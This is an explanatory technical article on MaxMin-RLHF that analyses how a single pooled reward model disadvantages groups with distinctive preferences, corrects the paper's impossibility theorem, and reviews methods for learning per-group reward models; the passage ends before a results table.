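# MaxMin-RLHF: why one reward model cannot serve diverse human preferences

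## How RLHF turns many people's judgements into one reward

MaxMin-RLHF is a method for training a language model on feedback from people who disagree about what a good answer is. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a single scoring function, the reward model, to judgements pooled from many people, and then train the language model to score well on it. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) claimed that one reward model cannot serve a population with diverse preferences, and they proved a lower bound on how much a group can lose when its preferences differ from the rest. They proposed learning a separate reward model for each group and training the language model for whichever group is worst off. Their argument depends on what pooling does to disagreement, which is mostly a matter of elementary probability.

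### The standard pipeline

RLHF starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) to produce the starting model. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. A language model treated as a probability distribution over answers is called a policy.

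The starting model then produces pairs of answers to the same prompt, and for each pair a person picks the better one. To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

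Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards mean a coin flip, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood: they look for the $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable, or equivalently minimises

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. In practice $r$ is a neural network, often a copy of the starting model with an extra layer that outputs one number, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe.

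Finally, developers train the policy $\pi$ to earn a high reward without moving too far from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The penalty is used partly because the reward model is only reliable on text that resembles its training data, and partly to preserve variety. Without it, the best policy would always give the top-scoring answer, even if only 51% of people preferred that answer to the alternative, an example from *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024).

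The optimal policy has a closed form, which Rafailov and colleagues use heavily:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The optimal probability of each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by the exponential of the reward over $\beta$, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Training only approximates this optimum, but the optimum shows what the method is designed to achieve.

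### Groups, shares and the average

These formulas don't depend on who made a judgement. The Bradley–Terry model allows for disagreement, but only as random variation around one shared reward. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two well-known labelling efforts, even with trained labellers. Some of that disagreement is presumably carelessness, but some arises because people want different things.

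Chakraborty and colleagues model the second possibility by dividing the population into groups. Each group $u$ has its own reward function, hence its own preference probabilities $p_u$, and supplies a share $\eta_u$ of the feedback. The shares sum to one. They describe who supplies the comparisons, which may not match who uses the product: a group with half the users and a tenth of the comparisons has a share of 0.1. Across the pooled data, the chance that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is the share-weighted average

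$$\bar p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_u \eta_u\, p_u(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

Fitting one reward model to the pool targets this average, $\bar p$. Suppose the model assigns probability $q$ to $y_1$ winning. Group $u$'s contribution to the expected loss is $-[p_u \log q + (1-p_u)\log(1-q)]$, weighted by $\eta_u$. That expression is linear in $p_u$, so the weighted sum over groups equals the loss for a single group with preference probability $\bar p$. Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives $q = \bar p$.

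A small example shows the effect. A prompt has two possible answers. Group A supplies 80% of the feedback and prefers answer 1 with probability 0.9; group B supplies 20% and prefers answer 1 with probability 0.2. Let $\beta$ be 1 and let the starting model give each answer half the time. The pooled probability is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76$$

The pooled reward model therefore scores answer 1 higher than answer 2 by $\ln(0.76/0.24) \approx 1.15$. With this difference in the closed form, the trained policy gives answer 1 with probability 0.76. It gives answer 2 only about one time in four, although group B would choose that answer four times in five.

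Pooling also discards the information needed to notice this. If everyone preferred answer 1 with probability 0.76, the data and the policy would be the same. The pooled reward also differs from the average of the groups' rewards. Answer 1 leads by about 2.20 for group A and trails by about 1.39 for group B, so its average lead, weighted by group share, is 1.48. A policy trained on that average would give answer 1 with probability 0.81. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that no deterministic method can always recover even the ranking of answers by average reward from anonymous comparisons, however many it has.

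RLHF can favour a majority's mild preference over a minority's strong one, because each comparison records which answer someone preferred but not how strongly. In one hypothetical example, the developer of a college-admissions chatbot asks customers whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather read something else, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This benefits the majority slightly and harms the poorer students much more.

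Xiao and colleagues show that the exact match between 0.76 in the data and 0.76 in the policy depends on $\beta$ being 1 and the starting model giving both answers equal probability. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the same reward model yields answer 1 with probability 0.91, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the policy almost never gives answer 2. If $\beta$ stays at 1 but the starting model gives answer 1 with probability 0.9, the result is 0.97, and if it gives answer 2 with that probability, the result is 0.26. Lopsided starting models seem to be normal. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting model's relative probability for one answer over the other was usually close to 0 or 1, possibly because longer answers are far less probable than short ones. A minority can therefore fare much worse than its share of the feedback would suggest, or occasionally better,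 for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences.

### Three or more answers

With only two answers, a single reward model can reproduce the pooled probability exactly. Chakraborty and colleagues claim that it can do so for every pair of answers at once, but this does not always hold. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models need not be a Bradley–Terry model.

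Adding a third answer to the example shows why. Suppose group A rates answer 3 equal to answer 2, and group B rates it equal to answer 1. The pooled probabilities are then 0.76 for answer 1 over answer 2, 0.56 for answer 2 over answer 3, and 0.82 for answer 1 over answer 3. In a Bradley–Terry model, the odds of answer 1 over answer 3 are the product of the other two odds, so the first two probabilities imply about 0.80 for the third. No three rewards fit all three probabilities. The gap is small here, but it means the fitted model may be unable to match the share-weighted average.

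What the fit does instead has a neat description. Define the Borda count of an answer as its chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative, with the person judging also drawn at random. (The name comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule.) Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the pooled reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace versions of the result back through decades of work on paired comparisons and give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, every answer $y$ satisfies

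$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big] = \text{Borda}(y)$$

where $z$ is a randomly drawn alternative. In words, the model's predicted win rate for each answer equals its actual win rate, even where individual pairs are off. The left-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so a higher Borda count always goes with a higher reward.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can assign any number to any answer, neither of which holds in practice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also assume that pairs are drawn uniformly. Without that assumption, Borda count depends on which alternatives people happened to see. Shirali and colleagues construct a case with two equally large groups, three answers and infinite data. Raising the third answer's frequency among the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, and more data would not prevent this.

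Borda count tends to reward answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others dislike. That can be a virtue, but Shirali and colleagues give an example where it looks like a mistake. Three equally large groups judge summaries of different lengths, with these rewards:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
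| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Group A strongly prefers long summaries, group B strongly prefers short ones, and group C slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. Shirali and colleagues give this example for direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and note that similar reasoning applies to RLHF.

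The margin is tiny, though: medium beats each of the other lengths with probability 0.503. With an indifferent starting model and $\beta$ at 0.1, the pooled policy writes medium summaries 36% of the time, only slightly more than a third. A policy trained on the average rewards would write them less than 2% of the time. In this example, pooling does much more damage by nearly erasing two strong preferences than by slightly promoting the middle option.

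Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the mixed judgements on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. This shortcut makes the promotion of medium much worse because, with enough people judging, medium wins both of its contests outright and becomes the clear favourite. In the two-answer example, the same shortcut removes group B's judgements from the data.

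### What pluralism could mean

A model could "represent everyone" in several different senses. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three of them. Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers to a question, steerable pluralism means being able to adopt a given viewpoint faithfully on request, and distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as some reference population would.

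Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate three kinds of pluralistic model by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic model would present the cases for expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions and leaving them as they are. A steerable model told to prioritise access for people with limited mobility would answer on that basis. If residents split 50%, 30% and 20% over the three positions, a distributionally pluralistic model would give the three answers in those proportions.

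The pooled policy in the two-answer example meets the distributional standard perfectly, because it gives answer 1 with probability 0.76, matching the population's preference. If group B has a legitimate complaint, it must therefore rest on a different standard. Real models mostly fall short of even the distributional standard. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions before and after alignment training, and found that training nearly always moved the answers further from the human distribution. For American respondents, the Jensen–Shannon distance (zero when two distributions are identical) rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B and from 0.43 to 0.56 for Llama 2 7B. A small $\beta$ or a lopsided starting model could produce that pattern, though the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

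Chakraborty and colleagues designed MaxMin-RLHF for a different goal from all three, a single compromise policy for everybody that treats the worst-off group as well as possible. Sorensen and colleagues separately discuss this idea as one way to score answers for a "jury" of people. The score can be the jurors' average utility, the lowest utility among them, or something in between. Shirali and colleagues give decent reasons to want a single policy: a deployed model often cannot identify a user's group, and on matters of truth or safety a common standard may be worth more than a personal one. But a single policy cannot give both groups in the two-answer example what they want, and can only vary how often it gives answer 1.

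## The impossibility theorem and what it assumes

In the two-answer example, the pooled policy suits group A much better than group B. Chakraborty and colleagues try to prove that this kind of loss is unavoidable. Their Lemma 1 gives a minimum distance between the pooled reward model and a group's own reward model. Their Theorem 1 uses this to derive a lower bound on the group's loss when developers train a policy on the pooled model. The qualitative claim is right, but the printed bound is wrong because it can exceed the actual loss when groups differ only slightly. A short exact formula works better than the bound.

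### The two statements

The proof takes rewards to be linear. Each prompt and answer has a feature vector $\psi(x,y)$, a list of numbers describing it, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, $r_\phi(x,y) = \langle \phi, \psi(x,y)\rangle$. Comparing two reward models then means comparing their weights. Write $\phi^*$ for the pooled model's weights and $\phi_u$ for those of group $u$. Lemma 1 states that

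$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}, \qquad \epsilon = \mathrm{TV}(p_u, p_j) - \max_{k \neq u} \mathrm{TV}(p_k, p_j)$$

Here $\eta_u$ is group $u$'s share of the feedback, and $D$ is an upper limit on the length of any feature vector. TV is the total variation distance, which for one pair of answers is the difference between two groups' probabilities of preferring the first. Group $j$ is a reference point, and $\epsilon$ is how much further $u$ is from $j than any other group is. The lemma applies only if some choice of $j$ makes $\epsilon$ positive.

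The theorem is about the alignment gap. Let $F_u(\pi)$ be the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns from group $u$'s own reward function, minus the KL penalty, and let $\pi_u^*$ be the policy that maximises it. The gap is $F_u(\pi_u^*) - F_u(\pi)$, and Theorem 1 states that for the policy trained on the pooled model

$$\text{Gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\eta_u)\,\epsilon\,\lambda_\psi}{64\,D^2 L_\pi\,\beta^2}$$

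Here $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Psi^{T}\Psi$, where the matrix $\Psi$ stacks all the feature vectors. This eigenvalue is zero if some change in the weights would leave every reward the same. The constant $L_\pi$ equals $1/c$, where $c$ is the smallest probability that the policies give to any answer. According to the theorem, a group loses more if its preferences are more distinctive and if it supplies less of the feedback.

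### Proving the lemma, and correcting it

The first step shows that preference probabilities differ by at most $4D$ times the distance between the weights that produce them. (The logistic function's slope never exceeds 1/4, so $D/2$ would be enough. The bound with $4D$ is still correct, but eight times looser.) Therefore, if two sets of preference probabilities are far apart, their weights are too. The next step is to show that the pooled probabilities $\bar p$ are far from $p_u$.

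By the triangle inequality, $\mathrm{TV}(p_u, \bar p)$ is at least $\mathrm{TV}(p_u, p_j) - \mathrm{TV}(\bar p, p_j)$. Since $\bar p$ is a weighted average of the groups, its distance from $p_j$ is at most the weighted average of the groups' distances from $p_j$. Substituting this, and replacing the distance of every group other than $u$ by the largest of them, gives

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_u, \bar p) \;\ge\; (1-\eta_u)\,\epsilon$$

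In the two-answer example, each group's only possible reference group is the other group, so $\epsilon$ is 0.7 for both. By the inequality, the pooled model is at least 0.56 away from group B and at least 0.14 away from group A. These lower bounds equal the actual distances, $0.76 - 0.2 = 0.56$ and $0.9 - 0.76 = 0.14$.

The first version of the paper had a simpler lemma, with the average distance to the other groups on the right-hand side:

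$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u\| \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2D}\sum_k \eta_k\, \mathrm{TV}(p_u, p_k)$$

The lemma's original lower bound is false. Its proof dropped the absolute values from the definition of distance. With them restored, the average distance is an upper limit on how far the pooled model can be from a group, but the lemma needed a lower limit. The conference published the paper by Chakraborty and colleagues in July 2024. In a revision that December, they replaced the bound and thanked Rui Yang and Han Zhao for finding the bug.

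The old lemma fails for three groups of equal size that prefer answer 1 with probability 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The pooled probability is 0.5, so the pooled model fits the middle group perfectly. But the middle group's average distance from all three groups, including its zero distance from itself, is about 0.27, so the old lemma wrongly implies a mismatch. The revised lemma doesn't apply to the middle group, because $\epsilon$ is negative for every choice of reference group. For each outer group, it guarantees a distance from the pooled model of at least about 0.27, and the true distance is 0.4.

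The revised lemma's guarantee therefore covers only a group with extreme preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues still call this group the minority, but they define it by its distance from the other groups, not by its size. Group A therefore qualifies even though it provides 80% of the feedback, and a small group with middling preferences does not.

The proof also assumes that one group is uniquely the most distant, and this assumption is fragile. Splitting group B into two halves with identical preferences changes neither anyone's opinion nor the data, but the two halves are then equally far from group A. This makes $\epsilon$ zero, so the lemma no longer covers anyone in group B, though it still covers group A.

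### The other assumptions

Besides a unique most distant group, the argument needs four things:

- Rewards are linear in fixed, bounded features. This is a fair description of a reward model if developers train only its last layer. Usually they train the whole network, and the features change along the way.
- The data are unlimited, so the fitted weights contain no sampling error. This seems fine for a result about what pooling does in principle.
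- The pooled model fits the share-weighted average exactly. With three or more answers it generally can't. The lemma survives in a weaker form, though, because one can subtract the error of the fit from $(1-\eta_u)\epsilon$. In the three-answer example from the previous section, that error is under 0.01 for each pair if every pair is equally common.
- Every policy gives every answer a probability of at least $c$. For text, $c$ has to be absurdly small. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, so $c$ can't be much above $10^{-470}$. The theorem's bound is proportional to $c$, so for a real language model it is positive but says almost nothing about the size of the loss.

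### From mismatched rewards to a worse policy

The theorem's proof starts from the curvature that the KL penalty gives the objective, which means that a policy $\pi$ that differs from the group's best policy $\pi_u^*$ loses at least $\tfrac12\|\pi - \pi_u^*\|^2$. The lower limit $c$ then converts differences in probability into differences in log-probability, and the closed form for the optimal policy converts those into differences in reward, divided by $\beta$. Finally, $\lambda_\psi$ converts differences in reward into differences in weights, which Lemma 1 bounds.

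The printed derivation has four slips. Two affect only constants: the proof uses 1 for the curvature instead of $\beta$, and it omits the square on $L_\pi$.

The proof also drops the normalising constants $Z(x)$ from the closed form. As Shirali and colleagues point out, adding a constant to all of a group's rewards changes neither its preference probabilities nor the best policy. Without the normalising constants, however, two reward models that differ only by a constant would seem to produce different policies. Subtracting each prompt's average feature vector before computing the eigenvalue fixes this and gives a corrected eigenvalue, $\tilde\lambda_\psi$.

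The slip that matters most comes at the end. The proof has arrived at $\|\phi^* - \phi_u\|^2$, so it should square the lemma's whole bound. It squares the $4D$ in the denominator but leaves $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ as it was. With all four repairs, the bound for a single prompt becomes

$$\text{Gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\eta_u)^2\,\epsilon^2\,\tilde\lambda_\psi}{32\,D^2 L_\pi^2\,\beta}$$

Since $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ is less than 1, squaring makes it smaller: 0.56 becomes 0.31 for group B, and 0.14 becomes 0.02 for group A.

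The printed theorem is false, so a different proof would not fix it. In one counterexample, two equally large groups prefer answer 1 with probability 0.51 and 0.50. $\beta$ is 1, the starting model gives both answers equal probability, and the single feature is 1 for answer 1 and −1 for answer 2. Every assumption holds, with $D = 1$, $\lambda_\psi = 2$ and $c = 0.49$. Under the printed bound, the second group should lose at least 0.000077, but it actually loses 0.00005. When two groups' preferences are close, the loss shrinks with the square of their difference, so no bound proportional to the difference itself can hold.

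The repaired bound is true but very loose. In the two-answer example with the same single feature, it implies that group B's loss is at least 0.0008, while the actual loss is 0.73.

### An exact formula for the gap

Both of those actual losses come from an identity that needs almost none of this machinery. Rearranging the closed form for group $u$'s best policy gives

$$r_u(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_u^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z_u(x)$$

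Put this into $F_u(\pi)$. The starting model's terms cancel, and for a given prompt

$$F_u(\pi) = \beta \log Z_u(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_u^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero when $\pi$ is the group's best policy. Therefore

$$\text{Gap}_u(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_u^*)$$

With many prompts, we average over them. The identity holds for any policy, regardless of how it was trained, and doesn't require linear rewards, a perfect fit or a most distant group.

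In the two-answer example, the groups' best policies give answer 1 with probability 0.9 and 0.2. The gaps are:

| Policy | Probability of answer 1 | Gap for A | Gap for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Pooled policy | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Policy with equal gaps | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Group B loses about nine times as much as group A under the pooled policy. By its own standard, group B also does worse than it did under the starting model, before RLHF.

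The identity also recovers the relationship that the theorem was meant to establish. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence is at least twice the square of the total variation distance. In this example the policies' probabilities match the preference probabilities, so the gap is at least $2\epsilon^2(1-\eta_u)^2$. This bound is 0.63 for group B and 0.04 for group A, reasonably close to the true values. With other settings of $\beta$ or an uneven starting model, the probabilities would no longer match and the bound would not take this simple form.

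A KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So if two groups have different best policies, any single policy, including the one that max-min training produces, leaves a gap for at least one of them. The last row of the table shows the policy that makes the larger gap as small as possible, and that gap is still 0.35.

I think the unavoidable part of the loss comes from having a single policy, although Chakraborty and colleagues present the impossibility result as a limitation of having a single reward model. Any policy that gives every answer some probability is optimal for some reward function, which Shirali and colleagues call the policy's induced reward. RLHF would therefore produce even a max-min policy if it were given one suitably chosen reward function. The pooled model is a problem because fitting it to everyone's comparisons picks a particular compromise,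 which nobody chose for being fair.

### What happens to real reward models

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested pooling on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they fine-tuned to write film reviews. They constructed two artificial groups. The majority, with 80% of the comparisons, always preferred the review that a sentiment classifier rated as more positive, while the minority always preferred the shorter one. After ordinary RLHF with one reward model, GPT-2 wrote very positive reviews but didn't keep them short.

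This disagreement is fairly mild, because a short, positive review would please both groups. Pooling their preferences shouldn't erase the preference for brevity. If two reviews are equally positive, the majority is indifferent and the minority picks the shorter one, so the shorter review wins 60% of the time. Between reviews of equal length, the more positive one wins 90% of the time. The policy may have neglected brevity because the reward for it was much weaker, but one demonstration at one ratio can't confirm this. It does show that a minority can have its preference neglected even when a good compromise exists.

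The second test measured the reward model directly. GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators, one that preferred answers an elementary school student could easily understand and one that preferred answers only a PhD student in the field could follow. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the ratio of the groups in the training data and recorded how often the pooled reward model agreed with each group's choices on test data.

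| Ratio | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Plain average | Average weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

(They report the plain average as total accuracy. The last column follows from the other figures.)

At 10:1 the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin flip would. Most of the drop in accuracy has already happened at 2:1, as expected, since accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. Once one group outnumbers the other, a well-fitted pooled model gives the majority's choice the higher score on every pair the groups dispute. The changes beyond 2:1 may be mostly noise. All the accuracies are multiples of 0.004, which suggests 250 test comparisons per group and a margin of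 error of about six percentage points.

As the last column shows, developers who test a reward model on data with the same mix of people as the training data will see about 69% accuracy at both 1:1 and 10:1, so the test won't alert them to any problem for the minority.

The two groups can't have given opposite labels on all of the same pairs, even though their instructions sound like opposites. If they had, the reward model would have been wrong about one group whenever it was right about the other, and its accuracies for the two groups would sum to 1. They sum to 1.37 at 1:1 and 1.14 at 10:1. Either the groups judged different pairs, or they judged the same pairs and agreed on at least 37% of them. The experiment therefore tests partial disagreement, and a pooled model could do worse with groups that are fully opposed.

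A more recent paper, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026), simulated 60 raters in three equal groups of 20, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. The pooled reward model agreed with one group 56.2% of the time and with the other two 41.2% and 40.3%. The paper describes these as a majority and two minorities, although the groups were the same size. The example with 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would predict this unequal treatment of equally large groups.

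But this is weak evidence for it. The pooled model's overall accuracy was 46.9%, whereas a model that had learned the average preference should do better than chance on the whole population. Overfitting is a likely cause, since the reward model had 768 input features and only about 730 training comparisons.

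## Learning a reward model for each group

If developers knew which group each person belonged to, they could fit a separate reward model to each group's comparisons. Usually they don't know, so Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups from the comparisons themselves. They use a version of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard technique for fitting a model when some of the data is missing, in this case each person's group. The method works in a simple simulation, but there is little evidence so far that it finds real groups of people.

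### Sorting people and refitting the models

Developers first choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each. The starting models have to differ, or there would be nothing to sort people by. The algorithm then alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each person $h$ to the reward model that makes all of that person's choices, $\mathcal{D}_h$, most probable:

$$u(h) = \arg\max_u \prod_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \in \mathcal{D}_h} \sigma\big(r_u(x,y_w) - r_u(x,y_l)\big)$$

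2. Refit each reward model by maximum likelihood, using only the comparisons from its current members.

If each refit finds the best fit, neither step can make the recorded choices less probable, so the process converges. It can converge on a poor grouping, though, and different starting models may lead to different groups.

In the two-answer example, suppose the two reward models are already correct, so group A's model gives answer 1 a probability of 0.9 and group B's gives it 0.2. A choice of answer 1 is then 4.5 times as likely under group A's model, and a choice of answer 2 is 8 times as likely under group B's. The algorithm therefore assigns a person to group A if they choose answer 1 more than 58% of the time. With one comparison per person, it misplaces 10% of group A and 20% of group B. With five comparisons it misplaces 0.9% and 5.8%, and with ten, 0.2% and 0.6%.

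So the data must record which comparisons came from the same person, and each person must make several. This is easy to miss in the first version of the paper, which introduces the method with a different formula, the mixture likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sum_u \eta_u\, \sigma\big(r_u(x,y_w) - r_u(x,y_l)\big)$$

This formula treats each comparison as if a different person had made it. For any pair of answers, it depends only on the average of the group models' probabilities, weighted by each group's share. In the two-answer example, the correct models, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, therefore score the same as two identical models with 0.76. The algorithm avoids this problem by multiplying the probabilities of all of a person's choices before it compares the groups. It doesn't need group labels, as Chakraborty and colleagues stress, but it does need a record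 of who made each choice.

(With more answers, the Bradley–Terry assumption could in principle separate two groups even in anonymous data. There are more pairwise probabilities than unknowns once a prompt has at least five answers. But the signal is the misfit between the pooled probabilities and a single reward model, which was under 0.01 in the three-answer example.)

The algorithm also finds groups where none exist. If each person makes one comparison, it puts everyone who chose answer 1 in one group and everyone who chose answer 2 in the other. After refitting, it has two unanimous groups, with 76% and 24% of the people. It would find the same groups if everyone preferred answer 1 with probability 0.76.

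More comparisons per person reduce this problem but don't remove it. If everybody is indifferent and makes five comparisons, the algorithm can split them into two equal groups that seem to prefer answer 1 with probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31. A sensible check is whether the group models predict new choices by the same people better than a pooled model does, which they wouldn't in this example. The same check can help choose the number of groups, since adding groups nearly always improves the fit to the training data.

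### The simulated test

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the algorithm on users simulated by GPT-4. Besides the elementary-school and PhD instructions, they used two more pairs of opposing instructions: concise versus very informative answers, and friendly, funny answers versus unfriendly ones. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. For each pair of instructions, the algorithm fitted two reward models to the 60 training users, and after four iterations it had sorted all users into the correct groups.

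This test is about as easy as the problem gets. There were two groups, and the algorithm was set to find two. The groups were the same size, although the method is meant to protect minorities. All 40 users in a group followed the same one-sentence instruction, so they probably varied less than 40 real people with something in common would. Real people may like simple explanations of physics and technical ones of cooking, and many would fall between the two groups. The test shows that the algorithm can separate clear clusters when they exist, but it provides little evidence about whether human preferences come in clusters.

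### What people's choices can reveal

Suppose half of all judgements favour each answer. There may be two opposed camps, or one group that chooses more or less at random, or people who have no preference but had to pick something. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices between two answers cannot distinguish these cases. The cases do differ if the same person judges the pair twice, or if people can decline to choose:

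| Population | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with their earlier choice | People decline, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| One group choosing at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

To measure lasting disagreement, Saravanan and colleagues take each person's probability of choosing answer 1 minus their probability of choosing answer 2. The variance of this difference across people is $\tau$. They show that

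$$P(\text{two people disagree}) - P(\text{one person disagrees with themselves}) = \tau/2$$

In the two-answer example, two randomly chosen people disagree 36% of the time, and one person asked twice changes their choice 21% of the time. If everyone preferred answer 1 with probability 0.76, both figures would be 36%. The formula assumes that a person's two choices are independent once their preferences are fixed. But people may remember their first choice and stick to it, which would make disagreement look more lasting than it is.

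In a simulation, Saravanan and colleagues tried to decide whether to treat disagreement as noise, to personalise, or to ask for more information. With anonymous choices alone, they did little better than guessing. They could identify all three cases reliably only when they had both repeated judgements and the option to decline. They also had 512 anonymous judgements for every pair of answers, far more than an ordinary preference dataset has.

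Even two judgements per person may not be enough to recover the groups. In a different population, 70% of people could prefer answer 1 with probability 0.94 and the other 30% with probability 0.33. Up to rounding, this population has the same pooled probability and rate of self-disagreement as the one in the two-answer example, although its minority is 1.5 times as large and much less opposed to answer 1. A third judgement from each person would distinguish the two populations. In general, identifying $K$ groups from a single pair of answers takes $2K-1$ judgements per person.

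If the number of groups has no limit, no fixed number of repeats is enough. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs two populations that produce identical data when each person repeats a comparison $d$ times, but that rank the two answers in opposite orders by average utility. Fixing the number of groups in advance therefore helps make the problem solvable, but the data can't fully justify that choice.

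A different remedy is to show people more than two answers. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that binary comparisons cannot in general identify the preferences in a population, even from infinitely many people, if each person makes finitely many comparisons. They also show that rankings of three or more answers, even incomplete ones, are enough to identify those preferences.

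Suppose half the population ranks answers 1, 2 and 3 in that order, and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. But if people rank all three, answer 2 is always in the middle, whereas indifferent people would put it there only a third of the time.

Shirali and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic about partial information. They find that, for policies trained on the average reward across types of people, even minimal information about the annotators improves the result, and full feedback from each type is enough to learn the optimal policy. EM uses an intermediate amount of information, linking each person's choices across many prompts and relying on the reward model to generalise between them. I expect this to work well when a few broad tastes, such as a preference for brevity, explain most of the disagreement,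 and badly when people disagree about different things on different topics.

### Small groups and shared features

Even with perfect sorting, a small group's reward model is trained on little data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) study this problem with known group labels and linear rewards. If group $u$ supplies $N_u$ comparisons, the standard bound on the error in its reward weights is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N_u}$. A group with 1% of the data therefore has an error bound about ten times that of the whole population. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, that group would have 100 from which to learn the 768 weights of a linear reward on GPT-2's features.

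Their remedy is to let the groups share what they have in common. They write each group's weights as

$$\theta_u = B\,w_u$$

where $B$ is a matrix with $K$ columns, learned from everyone's comparisons, and $w_u$ is a short list of $K$ mixing weights for the group. Each column of $B$ might represent a trait such as brevity or correctness. If a minority cares about correctness as much as the majority does, the majority's comparisons help to teach its reward model what correctness looks like.

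The idea is sensible, but their main theoretical claim for it is too strong. Their bound for SharedRep-RLHF depends on the total number of comparisons, $N$, and not on $N_u$. This implies that a group that supplied a single comparison would get an accurate reward model if the other groups supplied enough. The proof wrongly takes the error in one group's weights outside a sum over all groups, as if every group had the same error. A correct bound would have to include the error from learning $w_u$ from the group's own data.

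The experiments compare SharedRep-RLHF with MaxMin-RLHF, which uses separate reward models. The first task was writing film reviews with GPT-2. The majority wanted short reviews, while the minority's score was weighted 70% on positive sentiment and 30% on brevity. The second task used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%. For the remaining 80%, the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted elaborate, Socratic reasoning. The table shows the minority's average score. The last row is for a max-min policy trained on the true rewards.

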